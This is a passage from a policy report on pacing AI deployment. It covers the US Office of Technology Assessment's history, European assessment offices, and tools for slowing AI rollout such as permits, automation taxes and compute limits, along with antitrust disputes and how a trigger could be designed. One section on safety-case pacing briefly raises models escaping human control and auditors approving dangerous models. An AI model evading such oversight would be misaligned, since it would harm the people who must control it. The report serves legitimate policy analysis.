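- About 730,000 had left the labour force, some by choice but many because they were discouraged or had retired earlier than they wanted.

Of those who had found work and reported their pay, 45 per cent earned less than before, and 30 per cent earned less than 80 per cent of their old wage.

Suppose a gate had used these figures with the trigger proposed earlier for truck drivers, which required 60 per cent to be back in comparable work. The result would have been 61 per cent if any job counted, keeping the gate open, but about 43 per cent if only jobs paying at least four fifths of the old wage counted, closing it. (The second figure assumes that people who didn't report their pay did as well as those who did.) The survey also combined people who had lost their jobs five years earlier with those who had lost them the month before, so it did not show how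 many found work within a year. Its categories did not separate jobs lost to robots from jobs lost to imported cars, so an authority that wanted to pace automation would not have known how much of the damage automation had done.

The report gave a better account of the help that displaced workers received. Under a new federal programme, Title III of the Job Training Partnership Act, the states enrolled 132,200 displaced workers in the first full year, probably less than 5 per cent of those eligible. A Canadian service that stepped in as soon as a firm announced mass layoffs reached nearly three times as large a share of its country's workforce. When Congress was considering the American programme's next budget in the summer of 1985, the latest figures on how many people it had served were more than a year old.

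The office grouped its policy options into 11 areas, including help before a layoff, advance notice of plant closings, temporary wage supplements for people who took worse-paid jobs, income support during training, and better data. The report considered automation good for the nation as a whole, and none of the areas was about slowing it. In the earlier truck driver arithmetic, the options were meant to help people find work faster without changing the length of the rollout. The report also warned that forecasts of technology's effect on the number of jobs would inevitably be inaccurate, because competition and the wider economy also affect the outcome.

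Congress acted on the two options for a faster response. The Office of Technology Assessment followed up in September 1986 with *Plant Closing*, a special report on advance notice and rapid response. Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), then surveyed employers, and its report *Plant Closings* found that about a third gave workers no notice. In 1988 Congress passed two laws, described in Social Policy Research Associates' *Literature Review and Bibliography*. One required every state to set up a rapid-response unit for displaced workers. The other, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, required larger employers to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs.

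The OTA can't take all the credit for the law. Ehrenberg and Jakubson point out in *Why WARN?* that Congress had considered bills on advance notice every year since 1979, and that President Reagan let this one become law because of election-year pressure. The OTA's reports probably strengthened a campaign that trade unions and their allies had been running for years. But a law requiring 60 days' notice slows displacement only slightly, and it came nearly five years after the Senate committees asked their question.

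Other parts of the report had less effect. Laws passed in 1982 and 1988 provided for data on plant closings, but the Congressional Research Service's *Plant Closings, Mass Layoffs, and Worker Dislocations* says that for at least 15 years government data mostly could not be used to answer basic questions, such as how many factories had moved abroad. In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment also published options for redesigning Trade Adjustment Assistance, and Jamie Dimon was still criticising the programme in 2026.

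### How good the assessments were

The most useful evaluation of the OTA is the office's own, *Policy Analysis at OTA*, for which five staff members read 18 of its reports closely, interviewed congressional staff and held a workshop with outside experts. The outside experts praised the office highly, and one called it the best policy analysis group in the US government. In seven of the 18 reports, however, the five staff members found major or minor lapses of objectivity that they considered a problem. They heard no complaints that the office favoured one party, but noticed that few of the reports included options for less federal intervention.

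About eight of the 18 reports had little or no analysis of what their options would cost or whether they would work, among other things. When asked how they had come up with the options, project directors mostly mentioned brainstorming by the staff or the director "sitting and thinking". That would be a poor way to decide how many driverless trucks to license next year, though it may be good enough for a list of ideas to put before Congress.

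The reviewers also rated the analysis higher in the 13 reports that started from an existing problem than in the five that started from a new technology and its possible effects. They suggested that current problems may be easier to understand than future ones, though they were wary of reading much into so small a sample. Wise's results are consistent with this. An office can therefore measure how displaced drivers are doing more reliably than it can predict how they will do.

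The reviewers graded readability, objectivity, timeliness and analysis but did not check whether predictions had come true, so none of this shows how often the OTA was right. The office's most controversial judgement concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the office's staff of setting out to discredit the plan, and Senator Jesse Helms called the work "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, replied years later that the office had said the shield wouldn't work as claimed because that was true. The United States never built the shield that Reagan described, which favours Holt on the engineering but doesn't settle whether those staff were biased.

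Other critics objected to the idea that an assessment could be neutral. Richard Sclove argued in a report for the Wilson Center, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that the OTA gave a misleading impression of objectivity and hid the value judgements that go into any such study. Ogburn's critics had said much the same about "maladjustment". Defining comparable work as four fifths of the old wage is also a value judgement, and with the 1984 figures, whether the gate opened would have depended on it.

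### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of the House in 1994 for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut wasteful spending. Graves and Schuman argue that the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted to eliminate an agency that belonged to Congress itself, to give his party the moral authority for deeper cuts elsewhere. The OTA was an easy choice because it cost less than 1 per cent of the legislative branch's budget and mainly served committees, whose own budgets were under threat. Resentment over the missile shield and a belief that the staff leaned left also played a part, but Graves and Schuman think the symbolism mattered far more. Even the Heritage Foundation's witness, who argued against keeping the office, told Congress that it did "good work and useful work".

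Members of both parties tried to save the US Office of Technology Assessment. One amendment would have cut its budget by about a third and moved it into the Congressional Research Service, but the Librarian of Congress, who oversaw that service, successfully opposed the move. A spending law ended the office's funding in November 1995.

Other bodies did much less technology assessment than the OTA had, although the official argument was that they could do the same work. Congress asked the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisers, for more studies for a while, but its requests soon fell back to about their earlier level. GAO completed 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, while the OTA at its peak had published up to 55 reports of various kinds in a year.

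The OTA only published reports, and it still made enough enemies to lose its funding. The fleet owners in Dimon's example would have a much stronger reason to attack an office whose figures could stop them from buying trucks. A pacing office would probably need funding that Congress did not vote on every year, or a place within an agency too large to abolish as a symbolic gesture.

### European offices and GAO's unit

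Austria, Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Community copied or adapted the American model, and their changes are relevant to pacing AI deployment.

| | Began | Who steers it | Main method | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment, US | 1972 | Twelve members of Congress | Long expert studies | Lost its funding in 1995 |
| Danish Board of Technology | 1986 | Its own board | Panels of ordinary citizens | Lost its state grant; a private foundation since 2012 |
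| Rathenau Institute, Netherlands | 1986 | An independent board, with government money | Research and public debate | Still active |
| Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag | 1990 | A parliamentary committee | Expert studies by an outside research institute | Still active |
| GAO's science and technology unit, US | 2019 | GAO, at the request of Congress | Expert studies | Still active |

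The Danish board became known for its consensus conferences. For each one, it chose about 15 people with no special knowledge of the subject and gave them two weekends to prepare. They then questioned experts in public and wrote down their conclusions for parliament. In 1989 one such panel opposed irradiating food to preserve it, except for dried spices, and parliament largely agreed. A panel like this could help decide how many out-of-work truck drivers are too many, a question statisticians have no special authority to answer. It can't find out how many there are, and that kind of factual work was the strength of the expert offices.

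Members of parliament from each party jointly oversee the studies of Germany's technology assessment office, and a research institute in Karlsruhe does the work under contract. This arrangement makes it harder for one party to dismiss the results as another's propaganda. The office can also work quickly, and it published a background paper on ChatGPT in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released the chatbot.

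GAO set up its present unit, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, in 2019 and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. In April 2025, GAO published an assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment. It found that firm statements about the risks were difficult to make, partly because the technology was changing so fast and partly because developers did not disclose some key technical information. Better analysts would not solve the lack of disclosure. The OTA's board could subpoena witnesses and documents, and a pacing office would need a similar power to find out, for instance, how many hours of work a company's models do in each industry.

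None of these offices has ever had the power to delay a technology. The Congressional Research Service's list of the OTA's powers includes hiring contractors, making payments, acquiring property and demanding information from federal agencies, but not delaying a product. Legislatures themselves have sometimes delayed a technology while officials studied its effects, as they did with a growth hormone for dairy cows.

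Congress never repealed the OTA's founding law, so reviving the office would mainly take money. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for it, but the final budget left the money out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats backed a request for the same amount, the Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported, and Representative Mark Takano's office said it planned to reintroduce a bill on the subject. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* calls the OTA the most obvious missing piece in the advice Congress gets.

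The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a federal advisory body, has drafted two bills that are more modest. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make GAO's unit permanent in law, and in July 2026 the commission was still seeking congressional sponsors for it. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would set up an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. The bills would improve the advice Congress gets about AI, but neither would create an office with the power to block deployment.

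### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody then knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are obvious, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

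Driverless trucks would present the same difficulty. If only 10,000 were on the road, a government could still ban them without much disruption, but it would have little idea how displaced drivers were going to fare. By the time there were 2 million, it would know, but the driving schools would have closed, many former drivers would have retired, and shops and factories would have arranged their deliveries around trucks that run day and night.

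Collingridge advised people to assume that they would be wrong and to choose technologies, and ways of introducing them, that made mistakes quick to discover and cheap to correct. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. His advice means watching for trouble after a technology is introduced, keeping alternatives in use, and being suspicious of anything that takes ten years to build and is worthwhile only on a huge scale. He would probably have preferred a staged rollout to a single large one, provided that somebody measured the results and each stage was small enough to undo. A pacing rule fits this advice fairly well in principle, but the figures from each stage must arrive before the next one begins, and the 1986 report took 28 months.

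In the 1980s, Dutch researchers, some of them working with the forerunner of the Rathenau Institute, looked for a way around the dilemma. Their "constructive technology assessment" involves users and critics while engineers are still designing a product, so that some problems are found before they become expensive to fix. It should work best for problems that people can notice in a prototype. For example, truck drivers consulted about a driverless truck could tell the designers who will check the brakes and secure the load, but not how many drivers will have found other work in five years.

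The philosophers Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt replied in 2010 that people know more about a technology at the start than Collingridge allowed, because its purpose is usually clear even when its effects are not. For example, haulage firms buy driverless trucks largely to save on drivers' wages, so it is clear without a forecast that drivers will lose work, although how many and when remain uncertain.

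The history of leaded petrol raises a harder objection. In the 1920s lead additives killed workers at American plants that made them, and in 1925 the manufacturer suspended sales while the Surgeon General investigated. Several scientists were already warning of the most important harm, that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the public. Few cars depended on the additive yet, so this was the early stage at which Collingridge thought control was easy. Sales resumed in 1926, and the United States did not completely ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. Despite the early warning and the pause, the manufacturer did not have to prove that the additive was safe before selling it again.

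## The means of slowing AI deployment and who controls them

In 1925 one company could take leaded petrol off the American market by stopping sales of the additive. Deploying AI involves more parties. Chip makers supply the data centres, developers train models there and release them, employers use the models, and in some trades an official has to license the result. A government could restrict deployment at any of these points.

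| Gate | Acts on | Who can close it | How precise it is | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Access to a model | The developer, or a government that can lean on it | By customer, country or function | Rival and downloadable models |
| Sector permits | Use in one trade and place | A licensing agency | Down to the number of vehicles | Neighbouring states |
| Limits on automating jobs | Replacement of people in an occupation | Legislatures, or unions by contract | By occupation, often all or nothing | Human approval in name only |
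| Taxes on automation or AI use | The cost of automating | Legislatures | Exact rate, uncertain effect on speed | Disguised layoffs, computing abroad |
| Limits on data centres | Future computing power | Planners, utilities, legislatures | By site or megawatt, years ahead | Building elsewhere |
| Limits on computing power | Training, research or total use | National governments, or the few companies that own most of it | By amount or share | Better methods, misreported use |

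### Releases and permits

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can open access in stages, first to a few trusted customers and later to everyone. It can also cut a customer off within minutes, which is faster than any other means of slowing deployment. But the developer sees only the requests that reach its model, so it may not know whether a haulage firm is using the model to help its dispatchers or to replace them. A developer that holds back alone also loses business to its rivals.

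In the United States the government has partly taken over decisions about releasing frontier models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that President Trump now runs the equivalent of a licensing regime without explicit authority from Congress. The White House decides what standards new frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. In August 2026 the leading companies and the government agreed on a voluntary review of such models, but the rulebook stayed private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it takes any account of jobs or schools (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Dario Amodei, quoted by Lifland, asks for a defined administrative process for blocking releases, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

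Staged release stops working once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, and nobody can recall it. According to The AI Daily Brief, nearly every major technology company signed a letter in July urging the administration to protect open-source AI. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, OpenAI joined after a short delay, and Anthropic did not sign. A rumoured ban on Chinese open models might keep them out of large American firms, which have lawyers and auditors, but it would do little about copies already downloaded.

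A permit for a particular use avoids this problem, because a robotaxi that runs on a downloaded model still needs permission to carry passengers. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles licenses the cars and the Public Utilities Commission licenses the passenger service. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the department had Cruise halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night. In October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, while Waymo continued to operate.

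An agency can slow one company's deployment in one city, by a stated number of cars, without restricting anyone else. California's agencies used this power to protect passengers and other road users, and did not make the permits depend on what happened to taxi drivers. But a legislature could add a condition about drivers' jobs to the same permits.

A permit requirement can slow deployment only within the jurisdiction that imposes it. In May 2025 the company Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston, while California still barred driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds from its roads. A permit requirement in California would not have given truck drivers in Texas more time to adapt. Companies also need no permit to use AI for most office work. Clerks, who make up much of the vulnerable group that Manning and Aguirre identified, could therefore lose their jobs to AI without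 officials being able to delay it by withholding a permit.

### Limits and taxes on replacing workers

State legislatures have begun to fill part of that gap. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) uses "brakes" to mean measures that slow the automation of labour without discouraging AI use in general. Under such a rule, a hospital could buy any AI system as long as it kept its nurses.

In 2025 Illinois prohibited the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals, and legislators in Florida, New York and Pennsylvania introduced bills copying these bans. California law now defines community college faculty as human. Pending bills in New York, Maine, Texas, Connecticut and elsewhere would protect other occupations, including teachers, media workers and commercial truck drivers. Several states have also followed a 2024 California law that requires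 human judgement when algorithms shape sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer pays for treatment.

Legislators can aim these rules at an occupation, but most are bans with no stated condition for lifting them. The Illinois laws, for example, don't specify how many therapists would have to find other work before a clinic could use AI instead. Some of the rules exist mainly to protect patients or consumers, so workers' job prospects would be the wrong condition for lifting them.

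Rules that require a human decision can also become a formality. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each insurance claim gets through 48 in an eight-hour day. At 30 seconds a claim, the reviewer gets through 960, so an insurer with 20 reviewers could dismiss 19 of them and still have a human decide every claim. To prevent this, a legislature would also have to set a minimum time per claim or a maximum caseload.

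Unions can negotiate similar limits, as Hollywood's screenwriters did after their strike in 2023. Few other workers can do this, because just under 6 per cent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and Brookings found that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be the least unionised.

Taxes make automation more expensive but let firms decide how much to automate. Nearly ten years ago, Bill Gates suggested a robot tax that would slow automation and raise money for retraining. New York legislators have introduced bills to tax companies that replace workers, or to withhold subsidies from them. Brookings classifies these bills as "steers", which influence employers' choices, rather than as brakes. A company can avoid such a tax by blaming its layoffs on weak sales, and outsiders would find it hard to prove otherwise.

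Taxing AI use itself avoids that question but has other problems. One proposal is a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10% when the price per million is $10 but doubles the bill if the price falls to $1, so legislators would need to keep revising the rate. The tax would also apply at the same rate to a nurse who uses AI to write up her notes and a firm that uses it to replace its clerks. Economists' models of the best tax on automation assume that the government can distinguish between these uses.

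### Data centres and computing power

Local planners, electricity companies and legislatures can refuse new data centres. Singapore stopped approving them between 2019 and 2022 to save electricity and land, and developers built across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor instead. Singaporean firms could use those computers almost as easily as ones at home. Refusals are also slow to take effect, because a large data centre takes years to plan and build and existing ones keep running. They suit a government worried about its power grid much better than one worried about drivers losing their jobs this year.

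Limiting the use of computing power is more direct. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors can measure computing power by operations per second or memory, and only a few companies have enough for frontier work. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that courts and regulators might treat training computation as a proxy for risk even where no statute sets a threshold.

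A limit on training computation becomes a worse proxy for a model's abilities as methods improve. If developers halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, after three years a fixed limit would allow models with abilities that today take eight times the limit to train. Developers can also get more out of an existing model by giving it better tools or running many copies together, without a training run that would cross the limit.

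### Input limits, safety gates and speed limits

Most proposals to use computing power as a gate apply to AI development. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) divides such proposals into three types. Input limits reduce the resources that go into improving AI, safety gates set standards that a company must meet before developing further, and speed limits cap how much progress is allowed at a time. Leicht wants governments to combine them in sequence, and fears that unprepared politicians will use cruder means in a crisis, such as shutting down a laboratory or banning new models.

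He also separates pacing from safety legislation. Someone could oppose every safety requirement and still want slower progress, because it gives defenders and legislators time to react. He thinks AI progress should speed up when people are comfortable with security and resilience, and slow down when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. This is close to what this report means by a pacing rule, but he doesn't say how an official would know that institutions were about to be overwhelmed.

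Other supporters are no clearer on this point. Mowshowitz's collection of reactions in *The Pacing of the Frontier* includes one from an advocate of a speed limit who has no idea how to measure it. Dean W. Ball, who signed the July statement, expects a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", which would help little if society is already struggling to keep up.

The AI Futures Project has supplied the most numbers. In August 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for reducing the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad:

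1. Companies stop improving their models for a while. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their computing power on serving customers.
2. Companies spend at least 70 per cent of their computing power on customers and 25 per cent on safety research, whose code and results they must publish. This leaves 5 per cent for everything else. The government measures how capable the models are and adjusts the shares.
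3. Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
4. Independent assessors estimate the risk each company creates, and the government sets a maximum, for example a 1 per cent existential risk per month.

They would start with the first, which is the simplest, and then choose between the second and third. They consider the fourth the best in principle but the hardest to carry out. Their example of a maximum risk, 1 per cent a month, is not especially cautious, since it adds up to about 11 per cent a year.

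In November Larsen and Dean worked out how to check an input limit. Each company would log every job its chips run, classify each job by whether it helps make models more capable, and publish the totals after an outside audit. Their estimate of a year's delay assumes that companies may devote no more than 15 per cent to capabilities research from January 2027. They admit that many jobs are hard to classify, and a company under pressure would be tempted to decide those cases in its own favour. Leicht also thinks input limits are fairly easy to game.

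Time limits need no such classification, but their effects depend on which step they delay. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout a period of very rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He estimates that delaying a new model's main training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because researchers would keep working in the meantime, though he suspects this figure is slightly too low.

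The project's members are much less keen on pacing by safety case, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control before releasing it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that release should not be the only point at which models are checked. Spies could steal a company's methods before any release, and a company that planned to stop just short of danger might not manage to stop in time. Nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of great harm is safe, so he expects auditors to rely on loose judgement and to approve dangerous models under commercial pressure. They might also favour some companies over others. For now he prefers fixed limits, such as barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research.

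Some of this applies to a gate that depends on re-employment. An agency that waited until the figures for drivers looked bad would also slow deployment late, because fleet owners would already have ordered the next trucks. The objection about judgement applies less, since statisticians know how to count people who have found work, although somebody still has to decide which jobs are comparable.

### When slower development means faster deployment

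Input limits can work against the people whom a deployment gate would protect. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company starts by spending 64 per cent of its computing power on capabilities research and 19 per cent on serving customers. After the change, research gets 19 per cent and customers get 51 per cent, or 2.7 times as much computing power from the same chips. The rest goes mostly to safety research and monitoring for misuse. The company still has to pay for the chips, so it has a strong reason to cut prices and look for new business. Under the August plan's first option, customers would get all the computing power, more than five times their initial share.

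The think tank IFP proposes that if automated AI research passes a dangerous threshold, one aim should be to move computing power and talent into serving customers and building new applications, so that existing capabilities spread faster. According to Leicht, Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might shift computing power from research to customers, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, prefers great products to a potentially uncontrollable research race.

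How much deployment would speed up depends on what is limiting it. If customers are waiting for computing power, deployment could speed up a great deal within months. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations adopt AI only as fast as they can reorganise, cheaper access will make less difference. Customers would also have less capable models than they otherwise would, which might delay the automation of some jobs. The change would probably affect clerks before truck drivers, because a driverless truck does most of its computing on board.

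A government that wanted to slow both AI development and deployment could direct a larger share of computing power to safety research, or limit research while keeping sector permits. The AI Futures Project aimed instead to reduce extinction risk, and for that purpose it may be a good tradeoff to use more AI in offices and less in AI research.

### Who should decide

A company that slows deployment alone risks falling behind its competitors, so several companies want to act together. American antitrust law makes that risky. Amodei wrote in September that companies would need a waiver to coordinate their pace, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that both remarks appear in a lawsuit. Four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed it on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, and they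 want to represent all such subscribers in the country. They argue that an agreement to improve more slowly gives customers less for their money. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to companies slowing down independently.

The companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable, because market leaders who agree to hold back new products can protect their profits as well as the public. A limit set by law would largely avoid this problem, since the companies would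 be following a statute rather than an agreement with one another.

The "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that state legislators requested in September would nevertheless be a deal of this kind. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wanted outsiders to be able to verify it, and presented it as a supplement to government action, which they expected to be too slow. The framework is hard to distinguish from what the subscribers sued over two weeks later.

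Karpf doubts that companies would keep such promises once they became expensive. He focuses on Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to have those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators on ordinary salaries to end up applying for the jobs of the engineers beside them, who earn several times as much. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

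Amodei answers this kind of criticism with what he calls a "Race to the Top". In his November essay he writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Rivals then take an interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but thinks that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence, and that its standards are too low. Still, Amodei agrees with much of Karpf's argument. Besides compulsory evaluators, he wants a law that lets states go further and keeps companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. The law would not settle who pays the evaluators, and Karpf's point about salaries applies to them too.

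Even a company that kept every promise would be badly placed to pace deployment, because it has no duty to former truck drivers and no records of what happened to them. A government can get those records, but a White House that follows unpublished rules could speed up its friends' products and slow down its rivals'. Lifland sees huge problems with letting the government block models, but still prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities. Congress may soon have more say. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027.

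Opponents of any limit argue that China would not observe it. Westover replies that the United States is several months ahead, and that the real lead is larger because Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American ones. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American development would leave those companies less to copy or steal. An international limit would need inspection. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes research on how to prove, for example, that a set of chips is being used to serve customers and not to train a new model.

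These arguments are about developing AI rather than deploying it. If the United States licensed driverless trucks more slowly than China did, American freight would cost more than it might have, but Chinese fleets would not take over domestic routes such as Dallas to Houston. The worry about China is stronger for industries that sell abroad, such as software, where a foreign company with fewer restrictions could win the customers.

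### Which gates could follow a measurement

Sector permits are the easiest to tie to adaptive capacity. An agency that licenses driverless vehicles already knows how many are on the road, and it could license more in states where displaced drivers were finding work and fewer in states where they weren't. A tax could similarly rise when re-employment fell, though firms might rush to automate before an expected increase. Staged release suits dangers such as cyberattacks, where the developer can compare what a model does with how well defenders are prepared. Limits on computing power and data centres fit poorly, because tightening them after a bad year for truck drivers would also slow down a hospital's diagnostic software.

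None of the 2026 pacing proposals described above ties the pace of deployment to a stated measurement of society's capacity to adapt. Lifland and colleagues would adjust their limits to the models' capabilities, and IFP would base its thresholds on the risks of automated research. Brookings reports on bills that would require employers to assess the effects of automation before introducing it, and on others, including a bipartisan bill in Congress, that would require them to disclose layoffs caused by AI. Those bills could supply data for a trigger for slowing deployment, but they don't contain one. Gandhi and colleagues come closer by suggesting that a model's safeguards match each country's defences, but they don't include a trigger either.

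A 2023 California bill had some of the parts needed to pace deployment by its effects on jobs. It would have required a human operator in heavy self-driving vehicles, and a state report on the technology's effects on safety and employment before legislators considered lifting that requirement. It did not specify a level of employment at which they should lift it. The legislature passed the bill by a large majority, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that existing law gave the state enough authority.

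## Turning a measurement into a rule, and the case that it cannot be done

California's vetoed bill would have given legislators a report on truck drivers' jobs and left them to debate what it meant. A trigger is a rule that settles that question in advance. It has to specify a numerical threshold and several less obvious terms.

### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a state licenses driverless trucks in batches, surveys displaced drivers every quarter, and stops licensing new batches when fewer than 60 per cent of them have found comparable work within a year. If the survey reaches 1,000 drivers, chance can move the result by about 3 percentage points in either direction. Results of 59 and 61 per cent may therefore reflect the same true rate.

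Suppose six consecutive quarterly readings are 62, 59, 61, 59, 62 and 66 per cent. If the gate closes below 60 and reopens above it, it closes twice and reopens twice, and no haulage firm could plan around that. If it closes below 60 but reopens only above 65, it closes once, at the first 59, and stays closed until the 66. A thermostat works the same way, switching the boiler on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one.

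The state could also require two bad quarters in a row before acting. With these figures the gate would never close, which is the right result if the two 59s were bad luck. If the trouble is real, the rule delays the response by three months.

A closed gate also needs an end date, after which it reopens unless the legislature votes to keep it closed. Otherwise it could become a permanent ban through neglect, for instance if a budget cut ended the survey. A government shutdown can also interrupt the data. The American shutdown in the autumn of 2025 stopped the monthly household survey, so the country has no official unemployment rate for that October.

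The United States already has a trigger with several of these parts. Its Extended Benefits programme, which dates from 1970, gives jobless people extra weeks of unemployment insurance when unemployment in their state is high. States may choose a version in which the extra weeks start when unemployment averages at least 6.5 per cent over three months and is at least 10 per cent higher than in the same months of one of the previous two years. Once the programme starts or stops in a state, it stays on or off for at least 13 weeks.

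The comparison with earlier years became a problem after the financial crisis of 2008. In a state where unemployment had stayed at 10 per cent for three years, the rate was no longer rising, so the extra weeks of benefits would have stopped while jobs were still as scarce. In December 2010 Congress let states include a third earlier year in the comparison. In an economic policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) criticises the programme because its triggers can fire late and unevenly, and because Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions.

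### How much capacity is enough

It is easier to design the parts of a pacing rule than to defend the rule as a whole. Leicht, who supports preparing to pace AI development, admits that "no one knows what that means" or how to put it into practice. He still wants governments to work out the mechanisms now, because he expects them to try pacing soon, whether or not they are ready.

The first difficulty in writing a deployment rule is setting the threshold. Nobody can prove that 60 per cent of drivers back in work is enough and 55 per cent is too few, and the trial assessment of Australia did not define adequate preparedness.

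However, many laws use thresholds that nobody can prove are correct. The drink-driving limit is 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood in England and 50 in Scotland, although the same level is equally dangerous in both countries. Both limits are defensible because researchers have measured how the risk of a crash rises with blood alcohol, so legislators can see how much risk they are accepting when they choose a limit.

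Parts of such a curve exist for job loss. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter, in *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), followed men in Pennsylvania who had lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs. Their death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the following year and still 10 to 15 per cent higher twenty years later. For a man who lost his job at 40, that implies a life shorter by a year to a year and a half. A legislature could weigh that loss against the lives that safer trucks would save and choose a threshold, which would be a political choice with some evidence behind it. No comparable curve exists for a whole society's capacity to adapt, so the objection is still a strong one against a trigger based on a national index.

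### Capacity that grows with use

Another objection is that people learn to adapt to AI through experience with it, so a rule that blocks deployment until society is ready would keep people from getting the experience they need to become ready. OpenAI has long used this kind of argument to defend "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing models in steps so that people can get used to each one. Sam Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and write regulations.

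Suppose that training colleges can retrain 100,000 drivers a year, and that each year at full capacity lets them expand by 20 per cent. A rule that bars driverless trucks until the colleges can retrain 200,000 drivers a year will never be lifted, because colleges with nobody to retrain have no reason to expand. If the state instead licenses only enough trucks each year to displace as many drivers as the colleges can retrain, all 2 million drivers can be retrained in just under nine years, compared with twenty if the colleges did not grow.

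The objection therefore rules out demanding full capacity in advance, but not a staged rollout, which OpenAI already describes. A rule would differ from OpenAI's version in who decides when the next stage begins. A developer goes by its own schedule and its rivals' progress, so it may release a new model before people have finished adjusting to the last. Leicht gives the example of computer security teams still struggling with one powerful model when a freely downloadable equivalent comes out. Too much strain can also reduce capacity, as in Levy Yeyati's model, where crowded retraining schemes make people give up. The best stage would then fill those schemes without overcrowding them.

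### What happens while the figures arrive

Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI. A deployment gate that depends on government statistics would also fail to keep up.

Suppose AI's effect on jobs doubles every D months, and it takes L months to measure the effect and decide to move the gate. By the time the gate moves, the effect has grown by a factor of 2^(L/D). If L is 12 and D is 4, the effect is eight times its measured size when the gate closes.

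| Effect doubles every | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 28 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 8-fold | 128-fold |
| 7 months | 1.3-fold | 3.3-fold | 16-fold |
| 24 months | 1.1-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.2-fold |

The Office of Technology Assessment took 28 months to produce its 1986 report on displaced workers. If the problem had grown at the fastest of these speeds, it would have been more than a hundred times larger by the time the report was finished.

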